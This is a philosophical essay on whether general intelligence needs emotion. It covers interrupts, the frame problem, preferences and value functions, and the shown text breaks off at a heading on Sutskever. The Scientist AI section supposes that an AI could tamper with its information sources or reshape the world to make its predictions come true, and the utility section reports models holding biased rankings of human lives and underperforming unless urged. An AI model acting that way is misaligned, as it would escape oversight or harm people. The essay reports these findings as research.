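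A processor that can finish tasks can serve many needs by putting them in a queue. A single goal can also carry several conditions. Simon's example is a gentleman who satisfies his hunger with cooked and legally obtained roast beef, using a knife and fork and wearing a dinner jacket. None of this, he says, requires a special mechanism for emotion. A queue is enough if the needs take up only a small part of the available time and each goal joins early enough. Hunger, for instance, has to start well before starvation to leave time to find food.

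Simon says a system needs an interrupt to deal with urgent needs. Some processing must run all or nearly all the time to detect events that call for a change of activity, and it must be able to interrupt whatever else the system is doing. The system may then resume the old activity or abandon it. Simon thinks that in people, interruptions come from sudden events such as loud noises, bodily needs such as thirst, and alarming associations in memory.

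Simon equates the interrupt with emotion because the same stimuli set off both. A sudden, intense stimulus replaces a person's current goals with new ones, arouses the body and usually produces a feeling. Simon is concerned mainly with the change of goals. He thinks the interruption causes the bodily arousal, because animals still show normal emotional behaviour after losing much of the connection between the brain and the nerves that control arousal.

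The theory also explains why emotion fades with practice. A new cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road. With experience, keeping balance becomes part of the same program as talking, so the cyclist needs fewer interruptions and becomes less agitated. Similarly, an experienced salesman finds customers less stressful because he can predict what they will do. By this account, a machine would need its interrupts most in unfamiliar situations, which a general intelligence has to handle.

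### A delivery robot in the road

A hypothetical example shows what an interrupt adds. A delivery robot has three ten-minute errands to run. Its battery is at 38 per cent and loses one percentage point a minute, and the charger is never more than eight minutes away. The robot checks its battery only between errands, so it goes to charge if the level is below 20 per cent, which allows ten points for another errand, eight for the trip to the charger and two to spare. After the first errand the battery is at 28 per cent, so the robot carries on. After the second it is at 18 per cent, so the robot charges before starting the third.

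An interrupt at 10 per cent battery would be worse, because the robot would set out on the third errand with 18 per cent and have to turn back after eight minutes without delivering the parcel. The battery runs down predictably, so a queue can deal with it.

Cars are less predictable. While the robot is crossing a road, a car comes into view 30 metres away, travelling at 10 metres a second without braking. It will arrive in three seconds. The robot needs one second to get clear, which leaves two seconds to notice the car and decide to move. The robot's only processor takes 0.2 seconds to examine the scene fully, identifying each object and working out where it is going.

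If the robot runs this check every ten seconds, it spends 2 per cent of its processing time on it but sees the car in time in only 18 per cent of cases. Checking every 1.8 seconds would detect every such car in time, but would take 11 per cent of its processing time. A car that emerged from behind a van 15 metres away would leave only half a second. To be sure of detecting that car in time, the robot would have to start a check every 0.3 seconds, which would take two-thirds of its processing time.

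With interrupts, the robot runs a crude detector that looks only for shapes growing quickly in the camera image. Each run takes 0.002 seconds, so 20 runs a second use 4 per cent of the processor's time. When the detector finds something, the robot stops planning its errands and examines the scene in full. One false alarm a minute would raise processor use by about a third of a percentage point.

| Method | Average delay | Worst delay | Processor time | Escapes car at 30 m | Escapes car at 15 m |
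|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check every 10 s | 5.2 s | 10.2 s | 2% | 18% of the time | 3% of the time |
| Full check every 1.8 s | 1.1 s | 2.0 s | 11% | Always | 17% of the time |
| Full check every 0.3 s | 0.35 s | 0.5 s | 67% | Always | Always |
| Detector with interrupt | 0.23 s | 0.25 s | About 4% | Always | Always |

The detector is itself a scheduled check, but one that runs often and needs little computation. Simon allows for this, saying that a single processor can do the noticing by switching to it very often. The robot saves time because it does more demanding computation only when the detector has found something, and because the detector can interrupt whatever else the robot is doing. However, the detector will miss any danger that doesn't grow in the picture, such as a silent fault in the brakes.

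### Whether an interrupt is an emotion

Ordinary computers already work this way. When somebody presses a key or data arrives from the network, a signal makes the processor save its place in the current program, run a short routine and usually return to the program. Electronic circuits monitor for these signals continuously, and the signals can interrupt the running program, so an operating system meets both of Simon's requirements.

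A key press interrupts a laptop without causing an emotion. It need not matter to anything the laptop is doing, and it changes very little for a very short time. Simon's own paper describes a similar case in EPAM, a program that simulated people memorising nonsense syllables and could break off from one syllable when the next appeared. Simon counts this as a simple interrupt but also says that emotions play almost no role in existing programs, so he seems to accept that something can be an interrupt without being an emotion.

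*Emotions and desires as interrupts* distinguishes emotion from ordinary information processing by its power to interrupt. A system can detect a threat, judge that it isn't urgent and carry on, whereas fear interrupts what the system is doing. This is a plausible account of what fear adds to the perception of danger. But pain interrupts even more forcefully, and the chapter acknowledges that people do not class it as an emotion. Some emotions also hardly interrupt anything. Simon says that his theory probably doesn't cover the intense emotion of listening to music, and contentment tends to keep people doing what they are already doing.

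The robot's response to the car is more like an emotion than a response to a key press is, because a collision would end its deliveries. If the robot also turned all its sensors towards the car, ignored messages about new parcels and stayed ready to reverse for the next minute, several of its systems would be changing together in response to something that mattered. It would then have a functional emotion as defined earlier. But Simon's argument doesn't require a functional emotion, because a robot that backed out of the way and immediately returned to planning its errands would also meet his two requirements.

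A more capable system might need something more elaborate, because interrupts can do harm. Simon observes that an intense, persistent stimulus can keep interrupting a person's response to it, so that they never deal with it. Beaudoin and Sloman describe a filter that would protect a busy system from this. Each new goal gets a quick, rough rating, which they call its "insistence", and goals rated below a threshold get no attention. The threshold can rise when the current task is important and urgent.

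Importance and urgency are different. A person at the station at a quarter to five has fifteen minutes to catch the five o'clock train, even if catching it matters little. The longer a bicycle is left unlocked, the more likely someone is to steal it. The filter's rating has to combine importance and urgency, and it will sometimes be wrong because a careful assessment would use up the attention that the filter is meant to protect.

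Beaudoin and Sloman proposed to test their design on a simulated nursemaid looking after robot babies. The babies fall into ditches, run out of charge and hit each other when crowded, and the nursemaid gets more alarms than she can answer. Beaudoin and Sloman specified the filter without mentioning emotion, though Sloman and Monica Croucher had argued in 1981 that machinery of this sort would produce emotions anyway.

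The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argues that urgency requires emotion. If a car breaks down in the desert, a sense of urgency makes the driver look for a quick fix, whereas a calm AI might waste time on a proper repair. Conscious Entities' *Getting Emotional*, a blog post about Pessoa's view, replies that a person can calmly recognise that time is short and that panic might well get in the way. The reply seems right, because Pessoa's calm AI has a bad stopping rule, and a planner that counted each hour in the desert as a loss would also choose the quick fix.

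The premises may not hold for every machine. A robot with a second processor to watch the road could keep planning when a car appeared, but it would still have only one set of wheels, and something would have to decide whether they followed the plan or avoided the car. Beaudoin and Sloman think technology can reduce limits of this kind but never remove them. The premise about unpredictable threats is easier to escape. A program that proves theorems on a server, with no deadline, needs stopping rules but hardly any interrupts. A general intelligence that did most kinds of human work would meet sudden demands often enough to need interrupts, but Simon's argument gives no reason why they have to be emotions.

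### Dennett's robots

An interrupt can turn a system's attention to a bomb, but the system then has to work out which of its knowledge is relevant. The philosopher Dennett illustrates this difficulty in *Cognitive Wheels* with three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, and R1 pulls the wagon out to save the battery. R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon but had not worked out that moving the wagon would also move the bomb.

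The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It establishes that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, but the bomb goes off after it has begun a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The next model, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore.

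This is the frame problem in its broad, philosophical form. The name comes from a narrower problem that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons in formal logic cannot assume that painting a box leaves it where it was, so someone has to state this explicitly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that *M* actions and *N* properties require almost *M* × *N* such statements, because most actions leave most properties alone. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, a program would need nearly 100,000 of them. Logicians have since found shorter ways to express them, and the entry treats the narrow problem as more or less solved.

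The broad problem is harder because relevance depends on the task. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea needs to notice that it can now fill the cup, while one that is cleaning the cupboard needs to notice that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no fact can be ruled out in advance, since anything might turn out to be relevant to something.

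Giving R1D1 more knowledge would not help. Dennett imagines that it knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It would then know that the bomb has a 99.7 per cent chance of staying on the wagon, but it would also know irrelevant facts, such as that there is almost certainly no live elephant in the room. It would still have to find the fact about the bomb among all the others in time to use it.

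### Emotion as a filter

De Sousa proposed in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotion picks out what is relevant because reason cannot. "No logic determines salience," he wrote, meaning that logic can show what follows from a fact but not which facts deserve notice. Emotion makes some things stand out and pushes others out of mind, so the person never has to examine them. The philosopher Seager has developed the idea further, treating emotion as nature's solution to the problem of detecting relevance.

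De Sousa compares this to perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after a person has measured them, because what the person knows does not affect vision. Philosophers call such a process "informationally encapsulated". De Sousa suggests that emotion temporarily works similarly. A robot with something like a fear of bombs would have kept its planning focused on the bomb. R1 would probably have noticed where the bomb was, and R2D1 would not have gone on to list thousands of other things.

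Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, agrees that emotions mark things as relevant but doubts that they need to be encapsulated, or closed off from a person's beliefs, to do so. An emotion draws attention to its object by presenting it as good or bad, whether or not beliefs have influenced the emotion. To escape a bomb, a robot would have to use what it knew about exits. Majeed thinks encapsulation does let emotion work faster and with less processing, and stops a person's knowledge from overriding it. Encapsulation can also make emotion a hindrance, as when a nervous passenger knows that the flight is very safe but can't think about anything except the engine noise.

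In Majeed's account, the marking works because emotions feel good or bad. A machine may not need the feeling, since it would get the same ordering if it gave each fact a positive or negative score and dealt with the largest scores first.

### Other filters

The philosopher Dylan Evans has a more specific version of de Sousa's idea, in which emotion determines when people stop listing the consequences of an action. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent has ten possible actions at each of four steps, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 sequences. If the agent immediately discards seven of the ten options at each step, only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 sequences are left. Damasio's somatic markers are supposed to discard options in this way. But the reduction depends only on how many options the agent discards, and any rule that discarded bad ones reasonably well would work.

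Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, concludes that emotions are at most one kind of mental shortcut among several. For example, most people never consider commuting by private helicopter because they can't afford one, even though they would quite possibly enjoy it. Many decisions also stir no emotion that could guide them. Ransom adds that the frame problem affects theoretical reasoning too, since a scientist has to decide which evidence matters, yet Damasio's patients showed no loss of this ability. If they had lost their emotional markers, they must have been filtering the evidence in some other way.

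AI researchers have proposed filters that do not involve emotion. Marvin Minsky suggested storing knowledge in "frames", and *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* gives the example of a child's birthday party. Each frame holds what to expect in a situation and what to do if those expectations fail. A robot with a frame for parties would notice a missing cake without checking the colour of the walls. Dennett objects that such systems do well while the world fits their stereotypes but cannot recover when it does not. They then behave like insects repeating a fixed routine, and in the systems he knew, only a designer could correct this.

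*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that rules of thumb tend to work for one kind of problem, such as chess, and not for others. It proposes values as the general filter. Vision, for instance, picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignores a neutral background. But a value is not an emotion. If a robot prefers every outcome in which it survives to every outcome in which it explodes, that preference alone gives it a reason to look at bombs before wallpaper.

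The Stanford entry mentions a proposal by Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars that has no central filter. In their model, many specialised processes work in parallel, each identifying what is relevant to its own speciality. The relevant contributions enter a shared workspace, which handles them one at a time, so no part of the system has to search everything the system knows. It is still an open question whether the processes could identify what is relevant well enough in an unfamiliar situation.

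### Judging relevance before feeling anything

Another worry is circularity. Ransom argues that emotion may help a person decide what matters in a known situation, but cannot help them recognise what situation they are in, because the emotion depends on that recognition. A knife is useful in a kitchen and frightening in an attacker's hand. A missing carton of milk matters to a shopper until an earthquake starts. The person has to recognise the attack or the earthquake before the right emotion can occur, and by then the difficult part is done. Barth concludes more generally, in *Is There a Place for Emotions in Solutions to the Frame Problem?*, that nothing which itself depends on context can make more than a trivial contribution to a solution.

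One reply is that some emotions need hardly any context. A rabbit, for example, runs from a hawk no matter what it was doing. Ransom answers that few things are as consistently bad for humans as hawks are for rabbits, and that running away is too much like a reflex to count as intelligent behaviour.

This answer seems too quick. The robot in the road had not identified the car when its detector went off. It reacted to a growing shape and identified it afterwards. An emotion could begin in the same way, from a rough cue, and change or fade as the person understood more. The early reaction would still be useful, because it would direct slower recognition to the right place. Rough cues can't explain how people recognise a subtle insult or a bad contract, so Ransom is probably right that emotion doesn't solve the frame problem, but "trivial" understates the help it could give.

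The circularity also affects filters other than emotion. A robot that uses Minsky's frames has to recognise a birthday party before it can apply the birthday-party frame. The objection therefore counts against de Sousa's claim that emotion is the solution, but it doesn't show that a different filter would succeed.

### Learned attention in language models

Current language models have a filter of this general kind. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. As it processes each token, a component called attention scores the earlier tokens by how useful they are likely to be at that point. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 100 per cent and takes in information from each token in proportion to its weight. The conversion exaggerates differences, so scores of 4, 1 and 0 become weights of about 94, 5 and 2 per cent, and the model almost ignores the second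 and third tokens. The model learns the scoring rule by being trained to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text.

This is good evidence that a relevance filter does not have to be an emotion. The model calculates the scores for every token, including commas, so they are not short-lived responses to things that matter to it. The scores also depend heavily on context. Since each layer works on the results of the layer below, the model can develop its interpretation of the situation and its estimate of what is relevant together, without having to finish one first. This somewhat weakens Barth's argument.

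Learned attention, in its standard form, resembles R2D1 in that it checks everything in the text. It scores every earlier token and gives most of them almost no weight. This takes about 500,000 scores for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 5 billion for one of 100,000, and many parts of the model each compute their own set. The calculation is feasible because each score is simple and the hardware computes huge numbers of them at once. De Sousa's premise that a mind cannot check everything is therefore less secure than it looked in 1987, at least for the text in front of the model. The model also doesn't have to search through a list of facts from its training, because it doesn't store what it learned as a list. However, the Stanford entry cites philosophers who think the frame problem arises for neural networks too.

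Language models still make mistakes like those of Dennett's robots. *ProRAC* (2025), which describes a method for reasoning about actions with language models, connects their typical errors with three old problems in AI. The models lose track of what an action leaves unchanged (the original frame problem), miss indirect effects, as R1 did with the bomb, and overlook conditions that an action depends on. With the same method, DeepSeek-V3 did better than the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that a model can improve at this without anybody adding an emotion to it. Newer models have replaced both, so the errors may now be less common.

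*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tested whether models could deal with the frame problem by presenting it as a written prompt. Success on such a test would be encouraging but limited evidence, because the prompt already directs the model to what is relevant. R1 had no such help, since its designers had not asked it whether anything else was on the wagon.

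Learned attention helps less with Simon's problem because it selects from text the model already has. A new message has no effect on a model in the middle of a long answer until the surrounding software adds the message to the text or stops the model. If such a model were driving the delivery robot, it would still need something like the crude detector to interrupt it when a car appeared.

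## Preferences: whether a thinking machine must want anything

Interrupts and relevance filters work only in a system that prefers some outcomes to others. It is less clear whether every general intelligence needs preferences, or whether a machine that has them already has something like emotions.

### Hume's argument

David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anybody to act. On his view, reasoning produces only beliefs, such as that one thing follows from another or that an event will probably have a certain effect, and beliefs do not favour any action by themselves. A woman who believes that the last bus leaves in five minutes will run for it if she wants to get home, but not if she wants to stay at the party. If both premises are true, she must be moved by something other than belief, which Hume called passion. Reasoning can show her how to get what she wants, or that she cannot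 have it, but only if she already wants something.

Philosophers mostly dispute the second premise. A man who sincerely judges that he ought to repay a loan already seems to have some motive to repay it. Hume's defenders reply that most people also want to do what they ought, and that someone without that desire could make the same judgement and still keep the money. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) summarises Hume's view as the claim that even a belief about what it would be good to do cannot motivate action without a desire.

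If Hume was right, a machine that could predict the result of every possible action, but ranked no result above any other, would have no basis for choosing. It could still follow a fixed routine or pick at random, but its knowledge would make no difference to what it did. A machine that acts intelligently therefore needs preferences. The argument applies less clearly to a machine that only answers questions.

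Hume used "passion" broadly, so a machine that needs passions in his sense may not need emotions. He counted calm desires as passions, including some that people hardly notice and mistake for reason. A calm desire is a kind of affect, but it need not be an emotion, and a preference may not involve even a felt desire. Bostrom gives the example of filling out a tax return. Most people have good reason to do it, because it saves them trouble that would interfere with things they care about, but nobody would normally say they have a "drive" to do it. Bostrom avoids "drive" for machine goals because the word suggests a felt tug that willpower might resist.

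### A ranking without arousal

Suppose a delivery robot can take a parcel through a crowded market, take the ring road, or leave it at the depot. It gives each outcome a score, which economists call a utility: 10 if the parcel arrives on time, 6 if it arrives late, 2 if it stays at the depot and 0 if it breaks. It multiplies each score by the chance of that outcome and adds up the results. For the market, this gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.6. If the parcel contains a valuable vase, the score for a breakage drops to −10, while the other scores and the chances stay the same.

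| Option | On time | Late | Broken | Left at depot | Total, ordinary parcel | Total, vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0% | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Ring road | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Stay at depot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The robot takes an ordinary parcel through the market and the vase along the ring road. It has the same beliefs about the routes in both cases, so it changes route because one score changed. If every outcome scored zero, all three options would tie and the robot would have no reason to leave the depot, as Hume's argument implies.

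The robot has no functional emotion here, because the scores do not change its attention or readiness to act, and they do not fade after the delivery. The scores only have to be consistent, which calculation alone can check. If the robot preferred arriving on time to arriving late, arriving late to staying at the depot, and staying at the depot to arriving on time, a swindler could charge it a small fee for each swap and bring it back to where it started.

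The scores probably reflect the feelings of the vase's owner, but that does not give the robot any feelings, just as a chess program does not need to share its programmer's love of winning. A more serious problem is that somebody had to score these four outcomes in advance. A general intelligence would meet situations that nobody had scored, and it might have to decide for itself what to work on.

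### Gros's case for emotional control

The physicist Claudius Gros thinks emotion becomes necessary when an animal or machine must choose its own goals. *Emotional control* (Gros, 2011) calls the difficulty of this choice the "motivational problem". An animal or an advanced machine could do countless things, and it has limited information, time and computing power with which to choose. Gros doubts that any real system could calculate in practice which choice would best serve its interests over its whole life, because prediction is computationally very hard in general and even an extremely intelligent machine would know only a tiny fraction of the facts. Such a system therefore needs a quick way to decide what to aim for now.

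Gros argues that emotion provides this in people. He gives the example of a father playing chess with his daughter. The father may try to win, or to lose without making it obvious. His emotions determine which, and he calculates his moves afterwards.

Gros identifies emotional control with neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin spread through large areas of the brain and can alter how easily neurons respond and how fast the connections between them change. An animal may switch from a focused, decisive state to a curious, easily distracted one in which it learns more about its surroundings. Gros suggests that the control system should balance activities such as foraging, resting and exploring, since an animal that spent all its time on one would do badly.

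Gros also tentatively suggests that some of this control is emotional because it has a preferred level of activation. An angry person, for example, tries things that might reduce the anger and gets an internal reward when one of them works. He describes what emotions do and leaves aside how they feel.

Much of this seems right, but a fairly simple rule could balance activities. Suppose the delivery robot should spend 60 per cent of its time delivering, 25 per cent charging and 15 per cent exploring new streets. Last week the figures were 65, 28 and 7 per cent. Exploring is the only activity below its target, so the robot explores next. It has chosen its own goal quickly, without predicting the rest of its working life.

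Gros could reply that the robot has emotional control in his sense because it works to restore a preferred level for each activity. But a thermostat also has a preferred level, and if emotional control includes thermostats, hardly anyone would deny that an advanced machine needs it. A better reply is that a change of goal often calls for changes throughout the system. When the robot starts to explore, it might benefit from reacting to fainter signals and learning faster. A brief, coordinated change of this kind could be a functional emotion. This is a good reason to think emotion-like control would be useful. The argument that it is necessary rests mainly on its use by existing advanced intelligences, all of which are animals with related brains.

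A general intelligence may not have to choose its own goals. Gros describes a design in which an upper layer selects the right specialised program for each task, and he calls this a "placebo" for the motivational problem because people would still supply the tasks. But a machine that could solve almost any problem it was given would be generally intelligent by the definition used here. When Gros was writing, the leading systems were specialists such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Since then, single language models have learned to translate, write software and answer questions in many fields, with users setting most of their tasks. Gros says it is an open question whether a human-level AI must be a system whose task is to survive.

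### Almost any goal with almost any intelligence

If machines do have goals, their goals may be nothing like ours. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a mind could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He imagines a highly intelligent machine that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that calculates digits of pi forever. He thinks machines with goals like these would be easier to build than one with human values.

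The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible in principle, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine the goals they wanted.

The thesis depends on what Bostrom means by intelligence, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. He discusses a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but someone with this preference could still be excellent at planning, including planning how to get his pain moved to a Tuesday.

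Hume's theory supports the thesis against the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is truly good and then want to pursue it. If beliefs never motivate without a desire, the machine could make that discovery and go on counting sand. Bostrom argues that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. The desire to count sand might outweigh any motivating belief, or high intelligence might not bring such beliefs with it. Engineers might also be able to build a system so alien that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, but still pursued whatever goal they gave it.

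The forum post *the domain of orthogonality* disputes this, arguing that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, many combinations of goals and intelligence are impossible. The strength of this objection depends on whether the machine has to grasp moral truths in that sense. It would certainly have to know a lot about human values. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a follow-up to Bostrom's paper, describes a superhuman AI as one that would, among other things, run companies and motivate employees better than anyone else. It would need to know what employees want to do that, but it would not have to want the same things. If "grasping" a moral truth includes being moved by it, a machine could probably do most of the work in that description without grasping any.

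The orthogonality thesis makes it less likely that a general intelligence must have specifically human emotions. Bostrom lists motives to expect in evolved creatures, such as avoiding injury, protecting offspring, resenting free-riders and caring about reputation. He says an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. A mind that did not care about them would have nothing to feel parental fear, indignation or shame about. But a machine whose goal was to count grains of sand might still need something like alarm when the tide came in, so the thesis does not show that intelligence can exist without any emotion. The thesis also concerns which goals a machine could have, and leaves open whether it could have none.

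### A machine that only explains

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has proposed deliberately building a machine with no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it "Scientist AI". Its world model would generate theories to explain what people have observed, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The design is meant to be safe because a system that does not try to bring anything about should have no reason to resist or deceive people.

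Bengio and colleagues define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to classify things from examples need not be goal-directed if its training rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose it rains on 70 per cent of days like today. The standard training score is the logarithm of the probability the program gave to what happened, and under this score a forecasting program does best on average by answering 70 per cent. For a second program, whose designers count rainy days double, the best answer is 1.4/(1.4 + 0.3), or about 82 per cent. Bengio and colleagues would say that only the second program has a preference, because the data alone determine the first program's answer.

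This works well when there is a single correct answer and enough computing power to find it, but usually there is not enough. To estimate the chance that it rained, given that the grass is wet, the system would have to consider sprinklers, snow and every other possible cause, and for most questions the list is far too long. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for mountains with nothing but an altimeter. The system cannot visit every point, so it has to decide where to look. It would also tend to favour theories that take less computation to use, such as chemical approximations for large molecules instead of the equations of quantum physics.

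The system would therefore rank some computations above others. This need not be a preference about the world, any more than a route planner that checks motorways first prefers motorways to exist. Choosing experiments comes closer to such a preference. Bengio and colleagues want the system to propose experiments in proportion to how much they would reduce its uncertainty. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment for which they predict opposite results provides one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An experiment for which they predict the same result provides none. The system would propose the first, and if people carried it out, its ranking would have affected the world.

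A ranking of this kind can become dangerous. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. One that chose experiments might tamper with its sources of information. Their safeguards include training the system on fixed data without feedback from the world, giving it no memory between questions, and leaving people to carry out the experiments.

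So the system does need preferences in a limited form, but it doesn't need emotions to have them. Curiosity helps a human scientist decide which experiment to do next, whereas Scientist AI would use a formula for information gain and otherwise take its direction from the people asking it questions. The designers also admit that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what somebody with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. If that worked, the system would have had most of its intelligence before it was given a goal.

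It is less certain that the predictor alone would count as a general intelligence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, describes the predictor as "disinterested", meaning that it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. The paper puts any agency that the whole system needs, such as for creative thought, into separate code that people can inspect. If creative thought does need agency, the predictor would lack part of what people usually mean by general intelligence, and the combined system would have goals. The proposal is also largely theoretical. The paper sets out what converting ordinary text into training data must achieve, but does not provide an algorithm for it.

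### Rankings in language models

Companies have built very capable language models without writing down a ranking of outcomes for them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such a ranking in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked the models to choose between pairs of them. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

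They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², that measures how much the utility fluctuates. The probability that a language model chooses *x* over *y* is Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*)/√(σ²*x* + σ²*y*)), where Φ uses the normal curve to convert the result into a probability. If *x* averages 1, *y* averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The preferences are consistent if one set of utilities predicts most of the choices, including those left out of the fitting.

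Larger models were more consistent. The largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes, whereas choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce them 25 per cent of the time. Larger models also had firmer preferences, and the value they gave a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's choices, which implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its developers presumably did not intend this.

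This is evidence that consistent preferences can arise without anyone specifying them, but it does not show that intelligence alone produces them. The models Mazeika and colleagues list are all chat models, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. They suspect the models' rankings resemble each other because the models learned from similar text. Bengio and colleagues think a model trained only to imitate human text is not goal-directed, and that the further training usually makes it goal-directed. Comparing models before and after that training would help settle the question.

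The method has also attracted criticism. When a model had no strong preference, it often chose the same letter, "A" or "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as the model's way of expressing indifference, and count it as a 50–50 split. They show that averaging over both orders of the options makes the utilities fit much better, but this is weak evidence for indifference, because averaging would also improve the fit if the model had a meaningless bias towards one letter. More reassuringly, they found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave similar rankings in seven languages and with different labels for the options.

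Consistent choices between pairs are also easier to produce than consistent amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models how much a person would pay for various things. If a mug is worth $12 to somebody and a pen $5, they should accept the pen plus $7 in exchange for the mug. The models' answers did not fit any single set of utilities. The models were judging other people's preferences, and their own might be more consistent, but the result is a reason to be careful with precise figures such as ten lives to one.

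The most damaging criticism is that the rankings may not motivate anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the pairwise test on seven newer models and again found consistent rankings, which predicted about 94 per cent of choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each task was part of a competition, and they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others low. Other language models judged the entries without being told which outcome had been promised.

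| First prompt | Second prompt | Judges preferred the work from the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a highly ranked outcome | Promises a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises money for a harmful cause | Mentions no cause | 40.5% |

The models did no better when promised outcomes they preferred. Urging them to do well improved their work considerably, so they had not already been doing their best. The promised outcome did have some effect, since they did worse when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, and this training may explain the drop.

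By the definition used here, the models still have preferences, because their choices between outcomes reflect their rankings. But a person who strongly wanted a charity to receive some money would probably work harder on an essay that could win it. The models are a little like the patients who understood the card game but played it badly, because their judgement about what is better does not affect part of their behaviour. However, a plain instruction to do well produced the extra effort, and the models did not need to care about the prize to follow it. Their lack of effort without the instruction therefore does not show that they lack an emotion that would turn the ranking into effort.

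## Emotions as value functions and moods as running averages

A system halfway through a long task needs more than a ranking of outcomes to judge whether it is heading for a good one or a bad one. People often have some sense of this, as when a negotiator feels that a meeting is going badly before anybody has refused anything. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by scoring what they do, a component called a value function makes a similar early estimate. Several researchers have proposed that human emotions are a value function, or at least affect one.

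### Reward, value and prediction error

Reward is the score that a learning system gets at a given moment. Value is the system's estimate of how much reward will follow from its present situation, and the value function produces that estimate. The prediction error is the reward that arrived minus the reward that the system expected. A simple rule for learning a value from experience is:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

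The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one surprise moves the estimate. Suppose a delivery robot tries a new street. It gets a reward of 10 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. It initially expects a reward of 0, and α is 0.5.

| Trip | Expected reward | Actual reward | Prediction error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | +10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | +5 | 7.5 |
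| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | +2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 0 | −8.75 | 4.4 |

The reward is the same on the first three trips, but the prediction error shrinks as the robot comes to expect it. The late arrival on the fourth trip produces a large negative error. On the first trip, when the robot expected nothing, a late arrival would have produced no error. Human feelings also depend on expectations. *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee who expects a promotion and is sad not to get it, while a co-worker who expected to lose their job is elated to keep it.

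When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the system can learn from changes in value along the way. Suppose the robot estimates an 80 per cent chance of earning its 10 points, so its value is 8. It turns a corner, finds roadworks, and lowers the estimate to 30 per cent. Its value drops from 8 to 3, and it can treat the difference of −5 as a prediction error. The robot can then lower its rating of the decision to turn that corner, without waiting for the late delivery.

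A system without a value function has to wait for the final score. Suppose a task has ten two-way choices and only one sequence of choices passes. A system that chooses at random will pass about once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. All the other attempts score zero, so they don't show which choices were wrong. With an accurate value function, the system would notice each mistake immediately and need at most ten corrections. This comparison overstates the benefit, because the system would first have to learn the value function, but the advantage of early feedback grows quickly with the length of the task.

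### Sutskever's suggestion

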